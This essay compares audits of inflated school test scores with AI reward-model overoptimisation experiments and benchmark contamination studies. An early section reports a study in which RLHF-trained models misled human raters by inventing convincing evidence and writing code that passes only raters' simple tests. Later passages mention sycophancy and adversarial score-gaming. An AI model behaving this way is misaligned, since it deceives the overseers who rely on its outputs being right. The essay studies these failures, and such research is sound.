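Human raters do not share a reward model's pretraining, but the reward model may have learned the raters' mistakes. In their 2020 summarisation experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used hired labellers both to supply the training comparisons and to judge the finished summaries. These judgements could show that the reward model had stopped predicting the labellers' preferences, but they could not reveal faults the labellers had overlooked.

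In an earlier summarisation project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers. They also checked whether labellers were just rewarding length, because their models wrote longer summaries than people did. Correcting for length lowered the best model's win rate against human summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent, so length did not explain most of the improvement.

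That experiment is several years old, and it used summaries of short posts, which are easy to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied harder tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

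The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer to a question about a passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Those judging programs could run them on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

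The reading model was trained against two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest test cases, which roughly imitated how raters checked code.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
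| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase. The raters also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's code in the programming task.

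With the task-specific reward, raters made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In programming, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to try. A school equivalent would be an essay by a student who has learned to write for hurried examiners.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reading model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the shortened text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. Neither kind of model could learn much about which answers were right, so persuasive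 writing was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. In programming, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

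The objection greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not overturn the finding that raters accepted far more wrong answers from a model optimised to sound convincing. The raters could see the whole passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Human judgement is therefore a more independent check when raters have time to verify an answer than when they have to rely on how it sounds.

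### New questions with known answers

Grading against an answer key keeps a model from getting credit for a wrong answer by arguing well for it. But developers can tune their systems to a published test for years, or its questions can end up in the training data. Researchers have therefore written new versions of well-known tests.

An early example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that was the standard test of image recognition for years. The researchers collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Gains in accuracy on the old photographs came with larger gains on the new ones.

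In a school audit, this would be evidence against score inflation, because an inflated gain should shrink on the second test and these gains grew. The lower scores suggested instead that the new photographs were harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the researchers had matched the new photographs to the old ones. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

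Language models present a greater risk, because they learn from web text that may include the test itself. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* with GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

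Yearly competitions provide a steady supply of new problems. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released the questions. They found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The best models still did well on difficult new competitions, so memorisation did not account for most of their ability.

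These retests detect memorised questions, but most of them deliberately copy the style of the original, so they are closer to parallel forms than to different tests. A model that has learned a method that works only on short word problems will do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k.

### What happened to students later

College degrees and earnings do not depend on the format of a test, and schools cannot drill students for them. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) used both outcomes to study Texas high schools of the 1990s in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*. They compared students who attended the same school in different years. The pass rate that a school needed to avoid the lowest rating rose over time, so the same school could be at risk of that rating in one year and safe from it in another.

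When schools were at risk of the lowest rating, their students scored higher on the state test. This pressure also did those students some lasting good, as they were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25.

This does not show that the scores were free of inflation. If scores rise by 0.40 SD and students' knowledge by 0.10 SD, students may still earn more as a result. Earnings have no natural conversion into test points, so we cannot use them to measure how much of a score gain was real. Students may also have benefited from something other than learning, such as their school working harder to keep them on course to graduate.

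The results were worse in schools close to earning a higher rating. Students there did no better overall, and low-scoring students completed less education and earned considerably less. These schools had placed more of their low-scoring students in special education, which removed their results from the school's rating. An audit test given only to students whose scores counted would have missed this harm.

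Later outcomes take a long time to measure. The students took the state test in the 1990s, and the study appeared in the 2010s, after Texas had replaced that test. Chatbot developers face a similar delay if they want to know whether people who followed a model's advice were better off. A user's thumbs-up arrives within seconds but records only how the answer seemed at the time.

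## What each method can detect

To show that pressure to raise one score caused a gap between it and another, investigators need an independent reference measure. They also need to know how strong the pressure was, what would have happened without it, and how much of the gap could be chance. School researchers infer most of this from records and comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues could set or measure it themselves.

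| What the investigator has to know | School audit | Proxy–gold experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of pressure | The rules and their dates, but not teachers' efforts | n or the KL divergence |
| Outcome without pressure | An estimate from earlier years or other states | The starting model's own score |
| Whether both measures score the same work | No: different questions, and often different students | Yes: both models score every output |
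| Sampling error | About 0.046 SD for one state's two-year change on NAEP | About 0.014 SD with 10,000 outputs from each model |
| Whether the proxy can be varied | Only when a state or district changes its test | Yes: researchers choose its size and training data |
| Whether the reference can be trusted | It has its own content and low stakes | It is correct by definition, but may differ from people's judgement |

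### How much pressure there was

Researchers choose the amount of optimization pressure in best-of-n sampling, and they can measure the KL divergence at any point during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues could therefore compare results at different levels of pressure and locate the point where the gold reward peaks. School researchers know which penalties schools faced and when, but not how hard each teacher worked to raise scores.

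Researchers disagree even about how strong the rules were. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to test students yearly and act against schools with poor results. Many states already had similar systems, and Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, list three earlier classifications of them. For Delaware, one research team recorded consequences for schools from 1998, another found none in 1999–2000, and a third called the system weak.

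A rough scale can still be useful. Dee and Jacob describe a study by Carnoy and Loeb, who rated states' accountability from 1 to 5 and found that NAEP mathematics scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with higher ratings. Dee and Jacob counted the years each state had gone without school accountability before the federal law, from 1 in Illinois to 11 in states that had never had it. This count measures how new the pressure was, not exactly how strong it was. Their model assumes that each additional year without accountability adds the same amount to the law's effect, so it could not reveal a turning point.

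As a check, Dee and Jacob tried another scale, which counted a state's earlier system as weak if many more of its students were proficient on the state test than on NAEP. But inflation widens the same gap, so a state that had pressed its schools hard and inflated its scores could look like one with lax standards, as they partly acknowledge. KL divergence does not have this problem, because researchers calculate it without using the proxy or the gold reward.

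### What would have happened anyway

The original language model does not change while researchers optimise a copy of it, so they can score it again a year later or start several training runs from it to see how much the results vary by chance. In one comparison, Gao and colleagues averaged most of their results over several random seeds. They also saw similar-looking curves in the WebGPT setting.

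According to Reardon and colleagues, average gains on state tests and NAEP were almost identical in 2011–13, but in 2013–15 the state gains were 0.085 SD larger than the NAEP gains. Only 26 pairs of results were available for the later period because so many states were changing tests. The difference could reflect which states remained in the comparison, something that happened in schools, or chance, and no one can repeat those two years to find out.

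Researchers can use schools that the pressure did not reach as a comparison, but other events can change those schools' scores. Dee and Jacob compared public schools with Catholic schools in earlier versions of their work on No Child Left Behind, since the law hardly affected Catholic schools, but later rejected the comparison. National coverage of sexual abuse by priests had begun in early 2002, just before the law took effect in classrooms, and Catholic enrolment fell by nearly 10 per cent between 2002 and 2004. A change in Catholic schools' average scores could easily reflect which families had left.

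### The same answer scored twice

In a proxy–gold experiment, both reward models score the same text, so differences in the answers or in how they were produced cannot explain a disagreement between the models. In a school audit, they can affect the gap between two tests, because a student writes different answers on different days, perhaps with different amounts of effort. Most state audits also do not compare the same students.

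The two methods also differ greatly in precision. Suppose a state's gain on its own test is 0.05 SD larger than its gain on NAEP over two years. NAEP's error of 0.046 SD alone puts the 95 per cent range for the gap at roughly −0.04 to 0.14 SD, which includes zero.

Now suppose that a language model's outputs have a proxy–gold gap of 0.05 SD, and that researchers score 10,000 of them, each written for a different prompt, with both models. The precision depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies from one output to the next. Assume that this difference has an SD of 1, as it would if both scores had an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Then

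standard error = 1/√10,000 = 0.01 SD

The gap is meaningful only relative to the starting model's scores, which set the zero point. If the researchers estimate that zero point from another 10,000 outputs with the same spread, the standard error of the gap becomes √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014 SD. The 95 per cent range is then about 0.02 to 0.08 SD, which excludes zero. With about 3,200 outputs from each model, the gap would be twice its standard error.

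Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends such paired comparisons for software agents because matched differences leave less uncertainty than two separate averages when the scores are correlated. In this example, scoring separate sets of outputs with the two models would raise the error from 0.014 to 0.020 SD. Most of the advantage over NAEP, however, comes from the number of outputs. NAEP tests about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject, in about 100 schools. Reducing its error to 0.01 SD by testing more students would require about 37,000, more than the smallest states have in a grade.

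Even such a precise result can be wrong if the researchers mis-scale the proxy reward. If the proxy reward has risen by 1 SD and they have stretched its scale by 5 per cent too much, that mistake alone produces a gap of 0.05 SD. Results can also vary between training runs. If repeated runs produced gaps with an SD of 0.03, the uncertainty about a typical run would be about 0.03 SD, however many outputs the researchers scored from one of them. Training four models and averaging their gaps would reduce it to about 0.02 SD.

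A small standard error can establish that two reward models disagree, but not that the gold model is right. The disagreement counts as a fault of the proxy only because the experiment defines the gold reward as the truth. School researchers, by contrast, have to defend their reference test. Klein and colleagues cite Robert Linn's warning that a difference between trends on NAEP and a state test casts doubt on the state's claims but does not prove that NAEP is right and the state test misleading.

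A new test also shows whether students can use what they have learned on unfamiliar questions, which scoring the same work twice cannot show. The gold model in the 2022 experiment rescored answers to the usual kinds of prompt, so its scores would not have shown whether a language model had improved only on those.

### Changing the proxy and predicting the result

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of many sizes on different amounts of data while keeping the gold model and the prompts the same, so they could attribute a later or higher peak in gold reward to the proxy. A state that introduces a better test usually changes its standards, pass marks and penalties at the same time, so comparing inflation before and after shows only the combined effect. The audit questions in New York came closest to a deliberate change in the proxy, but they made up only a small part of the test.

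The 2022 experiment also tested a prediction. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula before they generated results for much larger values of n, so the formula could have failed. School researchers can also set aside results to test predictions. Reardon and colleagues tested their model's NAEP forecasts by fitting it to two of the three two-year periods since 2015 and comparing its predictions with the third. They also used 2017–19 alone to predict 2022–24.

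This is a fair test of a forecasting method, but it is less demanding than Gao and colleagues' test. They predicted what would happen under more optimisation than they had tried. In the school study, the NAEP results already existed, and the predictions depend on state tests and NAEP staying related in much the same way. An equivalent school study would have to forecast NAEP scores under heavier penalties than any state had used, then wait for a state to adopt them.

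### Real learning under No Child Left Behind

The school studies have their own advantage in that they examine an actual policy. No Child Left Behind required annual reading and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8 and aimed to make every student proficient by 2013–14. Schools that received federal money for poor students and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe penalties, such as losing students to other schools or having to replace staff.

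The law applied to all public schools at once, so a national rise in scores could have had other causes, such as the new teaching standards that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics adopted in 2000. Dee and Jacob therefore compared other states with the 30 that had already introduced school accountability, where the law changed less. They calculated how far each state's NAEP scores departed from their earlier trend and attributed the extra departure in states new to accountability to the law.

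Their simplest comparison covers fourth-grade mathematics in 24 states. Scores in states with no earlier system rose by 4.4 points more, relative to trend, than scores in the comparison states, and the difference grew by 0.755 points a year. By 2007 the estimated effect was

4.4 + 5 × 0.755 = 8.2 points

The researchers prefer a version that uses the number of years without accountability and includes more states. This version compares a state that never had its own accountability system with one that introduced one in 1997.

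| NAEP test | Effect by 2007 | Standard error | Effect in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 7.2 points | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 3.7 points | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 2.3 points | 1.4 | 0.06 |

Only the effect on fourth-grade mathematics is clearly larger than chance would produce. The journal version, Dee and Jacob (2011), also estimates it at 0.23 SD, a substantial improvement on a test for which teachers had no reason to drill. The improvement appeared in every area of mathematics that NAEP covers, from 0.16 SD in measurement to 0.26 SD in algebra.

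The reading estimate is smaller and also less trustworthy. The method assumes that without the law, scores would have continued along a straight line, but reading scores had dipped in 1994 and jumped in 2002, before the law could have had much effect. Dee and Jacob consider the effect on reading uncertain.

The mathematics result holds only if nothing else changed in the newly accountable states at the same time. Dee and Jacob found no significant shifts in poverty, household income or the share of students whom schools excluded from NAEP. They did find small changes in who attended public schools, but adjusting for them made little difference to the estimate. If the comparison states also responded to the law, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

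Scores were probably inflated in the same years. Ho, cited by reardon and colleagues, found that gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP by an average of 0.08 SD across 26 states in 2003–05. That figure covers a different set of states and only part of the period, so subtracting it from Dee and Jacob's estimate would not show how much of the mathematics gain on state tests was real. But the two findings are compatible, because accountability can raise achievement in a subject while the official scores exaggerate the improvement.

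A language model goes through a similar stage early in optimisation, when the gold reward is still rising but the proxy reward is rising faster. We cannot tell from Dee and Jacob's data whether more pressure would have improved fourth-grade mathematics further or harmed it.

### People who adapt and people who are affected

The gold and proxy models stay fixed throughout a run in the 2022 experiment. In schools, the people who set the rules can respond to them too. Dee and Jacob estimate that states new to accountability lowered their fourth-grade mathematics pass marks by the equivalent of 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007. The estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no change, but lowering pass marks would raise pass rates without any effort in classrooms.

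Schools can also change which students' scores count. Jacob found that Chicago teachers placed more students in special education after the city raised the stakes of its tests. Klein and colleagues point out that when schools hold back weak students, the average score in each grade tends to rise in later years, even as the average for students of a given age falls. In proxy–gold experiments, by contrast, a best-of-n procedure has to answer every prompt the researchers give it.

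An average gold reward also hides how effects differ between students. The Texas audit found that a supposed narrowing of racial gaps did not show up on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, Dee and Jacob estimate that No Child Left Behind raised NAEP scores by 5.8 points for white students and 11.4 points for Hispanic students. For Black students, the estimate is 4.9 points when states are weighted equally and 14.6 when they are weighted by enrolment, which suggests larger gains in states with many Black students. Dee and Jacob also describe work by Neal and Schanzenbach in Chicago, where students near the pass mark improved under the law but the lowest scorers did not.

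The 2022 curves are averages over prompts, with a single gold model as the judge. Researchers could break the results down by type of prompt, but with only one judge they could not tell whether optimisation pleased some people at others' expense.

School researchers can also study what changed in classrooms. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, combined data on achievement, district finances and teaching practices. In related work with Nathaniel Schwartz, they found that the law led schools to spend more per pupil and teachers to spend more time on tested subjects. In a survey by the Center on Education Policy, 71 per cent of districts said they had cut elementary teaching time in at least one subject to make room for reading and mathematics.

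There may therefore be a loss that no mathematics audit could find. Dee and Jacob looked for one in NAEP science and found no significant effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out changes larger than about 0.1 SD. They had no similar results for history, art or music. Surveys and test results in other subjects thus help to explain where a gain came from and what was lost in those subjects. The corresponding record for a language model would be its outputs. Researchers can read these in full, but the 2022 curves summarise only their scores.

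Finally, failing to meet the goal in schools can harm students. In Texas, students later earned more or less depending on how their schools responded to pressure. In the 2022 experiment, nobody used the answers, so a fall in the gold reward harmed no one.

### Many people or one optimiser

One might object that the comparison rests on a loose analogy. The teachers, principals, students and officials in a school system have different aims. Some want a bonus, some want to protect their students from a bad policy, and some ignore the test. A reinforcement learning run has one algorithm, which adjusts parameters to raise one number and cannot decide, as a teacher can, that drilling is wrong.

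There are good reasons not to apply the 2022 formulas to schools. Classrooms have no equivalent of KL divergence, and averaging over people who respond differently to pressure can hide a turning point. Suppose, for illustration, that learning gains in two schools follow R = d(1 − 0.25d), where *d* is the pressure. One school is at d = 1 and the other at d = 3, so both have gained 0.75. If pressure then rises by 0.5 in each, the gain grows to 0.94 in the first school and shrinks to 0.44 in the second. The average drops only slightly, to 0.69, which hides the opposite changes in the two schools.

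The audit's reasoning still holds despite the objection, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Gains can be concentrated on what the test overweights because a principal orders drilling, because well-meaning teachers keep worksheets that seem to raise scores, or because an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In all three cases, a second measure with different weights should show a smaller gain.

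The contrast between many people in schools and one optimiser in reward modelling is also sharper in the experiment than in real development. Companies choose among training runs, pay raters and collect clicks from users, as OpenAI did before the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The staff, raters and users all have their own aims, but Gao and colleagues left them out to get clean measurements.

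School audits are the better guide to deliberate manipulation of a score. Teachers know that the test is a proxy, and a few have cheated. The Chicago study of cheating teachers examined people who understood exactly how the score worked. Gao and colleagues call the equivalent in machine learning *adversarial*, and their models were too weak to do it. They warned that it could appear abruptly enough to break the smooth trends they had measured.

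## Whether the reward-model experiments drew on the school studies

The first school audits came about thirty years before the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The audits and the experiment both compare an optimised score with a second score that nobody is trying to raise, so the audits are an earlier method of the same form. Showing that the machine-learning researchers got the idea from the audits would take other evidence, such as citations or borrowed techniques.

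Similarity in form is weak evidence that the reward-model experiments drew on the school studies, because people in many fields check a suspicious number against one from a source with less to gain, and they can do this without knowing about American school tests. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from England's health service in the 2000s, when hospitals had targets for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients waiting less than four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

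### Campbell's example of achievement tests

The worry behind the audits predates them. Campbell, a social scientist, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. People now call this Campbell's law. His examples included achievement tests, crime statistics, Soviet production targets and body counts in the Vietnam War.

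In Texarkana, private contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought test scores could be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but that the scores lost this value once they became the goal of teaching.

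Campbell also saw why a measure without consequences is useful. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its vote counts and few for its census, yet people trusted the census more. He agreed with them, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently few political decisions had depended on the census. The same reasoning supports using NAEP to check a state test. Campbell's own remedy was to use several imperfect indicators together, but this is not an audit if they all carry rewards, because schools can then work on all of them.

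In another of his examples, scores rise without any change in teaching. A programme admits only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of them were just unlucky that day, so their average will rise on a second test even if they learn nothing. Best-of-n produces the same statistical effect in the other direction, because the answers with the highest proxy rewards are partly lucky.

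Campbell's law became a common argument against high-stakes testing. Ravitch (2012), for example, used it in *What Is Campbell's Law?* to explain cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. But the law gives no estimate of how much of a particular score gain is real. The researchers who measured that after Cannell's report worked within the testing literature. Koretz and his colleagues built on the NAEP comparison by Linn, Graue and Sanders, and Klein and his colleagues cited Linn on how to interpret a gap.

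### How Goodhart's law reached machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually trace the problem to economics. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had moved steadily with it. The relationship usually broke down after the banks began targeting them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about this in 1975, and *Goodhart's law* is now the general claim that a measure becomes less useful when people target it.

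Researchers give different sources for the popular wording of Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky credit a 1997 article by Strathern on audit in British universities. Gao and colleagues credit a 1996 chapter on accountability by Hoskin, as does Lambert in his lecture. If Strathern's article is the source, the sentence that machine-learning papers often quote came from writing about education, though the subject was rating universities, not inflated test scores.

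In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant made Goodhart's law easier to use in research by separating four ways a proxy can fail. Thomas and Uminsky describe this classification, and Gao and colleagues use it to interpret the coefficients α and β. OpenAI's earlier post on best-of-n introduces the law as "originally from economics", and its main text does not mention school testing.

### What the 2022 paper cites

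Gao and colleagues list more than 50 works, nearly all on machine learning or AI safety, and cover the origins of Goodhart's law in one sentence. The table shows which works in this history they cite.

| Work | Subject | Cited in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, "Reforms as Experiments" (1969) | Testing social reforms | Yes |
| Goodhart (1975) | British monetary policy | Yes |
| Campbell (1976) | Corrupted indicators, including achievement tests | No |
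| Audits by Koretz, Linn, Klein and their colleagues (1990–2000) | Score inflation | No |
| Hoskin (1996) | Accountability | Yes |
| Strathern (1997) | Audit in British universities | No |
| Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) | Four kinds of Goodhart effect | Yes |

They cite Campbell's 1969 article as one source of the key ideas behind the law. Campbell later said that the article had already assumed that several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem. The citation therefore leads to someone who had thought about using more than one measure, but not to the method of comparing gains on two tests.

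The experiment's design has closer sources in machine learning. Stiennon and colleagues had already checked a reward model against people's judgements, and Gao and colleagues took the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from that paper. Gao and colleagues also took their efficient way of estimating results for many values of n from WebGPT, and they cite Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for treating the square root of the KL divergence as a distance.

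The two groups also had different aims. School researchers wanted to know whether reported gains were real, while Gao and colleagues already accepted that optimising a proxy too hard does harm and wanted to measure how the harm grows.

The evidence supports independent reinvention, but Gao and colleagues may have known of the audits without citing them. Researchers read more than they cite, and most people know from their own schooling what teaching to the test means. An idea from research on schools may also have reached them through a work they do cite. Both the audits and the experiments compare two scores, but that technique is general enough for two groups to invent separately. Showing that the audits influenced the experiments would require a citation, a statement from one of the researchers, or a shared technique too specific to have been invented twice.

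### Schools as a warning about metrics

Thomas and Uminsky had connected schools with AI two years earlier. They list test scores as a proxy for how good a teacher is, which is harder to measure. They also describe teachers and principals in at least six American states who altered students' scores. This can hurt honest teachers, because students who arrive with falsified scores appear to get worse in their classes. Thomas and Uminsky took these examples from newspapers and cite none of the school audits.

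Thomas and Uminsky's example of essay-scoring software is closer to the later experiments. At least 22 states used programs that scored essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish scored well if it contained enough sophisticated words. They also cite a report by Ramineni and Williamson on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The software scored essays by students from mainland China higher than expert human graders did, perhaps because some students had memorised passages in advance.

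Here the same essays received both a proxy score and a reference score, as in a proxy–gold experiment. However, nobody had varied the pressure on the proxy, so the comparison could show a gap between the scores but not how that gap grows with pressure.

### Test theory in AI evaluation

Researchers have since borrowed more directly from educational measurement, mostly its theory of what scores mean. They evaluate language models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that resemble school tests. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats benchmarking as parallel to educational measurement and cites the validity theorists Kane, Messick and Mislevy. It interprets its scores as evidence of performance on the questions, not of underlying competence. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) draws on standard works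 on score reliability to study AI models that grade answers.

This theory alone does not solve the problem the audits found. Like Kentucky's test, a benchmark could pass the usual checks and still become misleading once developers start optimising for it.

Other work has borrowed methods for studying human examiners. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 AI models grade essays from the ENEM, a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The models' severity differed by up to 219 points. Severity also shifted in all five comparisons between versions of the same judge, in one case by 133 points. Anyone who uses an AI judge as a reference measure over time could therefore mistake a change in severity after a provider's update for a gain or decline in the work.

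AI researchers know about the risk of teaching to the test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists it with coaching and prior exposure to questions as problems long familiar in human testing, though the passage cites no audit. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) criticises AI evaluations for lacking the proctors, identity checks and appeals of high-stakes exams. School auditors paid close attention to margins of error, which is less common in AI evaluation. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

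### Audits of benchmark scores

Some checks on benchmarks closely resemble the school audits. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems only if they had been added before 5 September 2021. Like a new test in a school district, the newer problems showed that success on the older ones was a poor guide to performance on new ones.

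*CleanScore* (2026) compares scores on original benchmark questions with scores on reworded versions. To test how much inflation this comparison detects, the researchers trained four models on the original wording of 100 questions. The comparison detected only about 6 points of the resulting inflation, because it misses any benefit that carries over to the reworded questions. The parallel form in the anonymous school district had the same weakness.

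Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, go further in using the language of schools. They separate "exam-oriented competence" from the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and define the problem as

difference = benchmark score − score without contamination

where contamination means that the model met the questions, or material close to them, in training. This has the same form as score inflation, although it covers only one cause. Song and colleagues place their work among studies of benchmarks, contamination and model stability, not within educational measurement.

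Song and colleagues' audit compares a model's performance on clean and damaged versions of the same questions, rather than using a second test. One copy of the model passes a question to another copy, which answers it. In the clean condition, the first copy passes on as much of the question as it can. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies delete parts of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material. Damaged questions should not be easier to answer, so if the model does better on them, Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments have triggered a memorised answer. They found such improvements in several models.

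The number of copies might also explain the result. The clean condition uses one copy to pass on the question, but some noisy conditions use several, and several rewrites might help a model that has never seen the question. With only 100 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 points, and trying several numbers of copies makes it more likely that a noisy condition beats the clean one by chance.

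### A shared source in economics

The clearest citation of research on inflated school scores is in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), which cites Jacob and Levitt's work on cheating teachers in Chicago as evidence of teaching to the test. This is an odd choice, because cheating explained very little of the rise in Chicago's scores. The paper takes from that work the general lesson that a single score shifts effort towards what it measures, but no method for auditing gains.

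Their model has a closer connection with the school research. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of jobs with several tasks, which both Koretz and Jacob cite. The designer of a benchmark decides how much each question counts, and an AI developer then decides where to spend its effort. For a benchmark with one question, the best weight is

v = w × x / (x + rs)

where w is the value of improvement to society, x is how readily effort improves performance, s is the noise in the result, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. If x = 1 and rs = 0.25, the question should get 80 per cent of its social value as its weight. If it is four times as noisy, it should get only 50 per cent, because developers are reluctant to invest in improvements that may not show up in the score.

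This is close to the framework of Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, with v as the test weight and w as the inference weight. That framework explains inflation after it has occurred, whereas Haupt and colleagues choose v in advance to influence the response, and would set it below w for noisy questions.

They also propose a way to find the weights, w, that nobody publishes for school tests. They estimate them from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over and where they want people to stay involved. Mathematics benchmarks did poorly by this standard. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, firms, students and scientific users, any of whom might value mathematics more.
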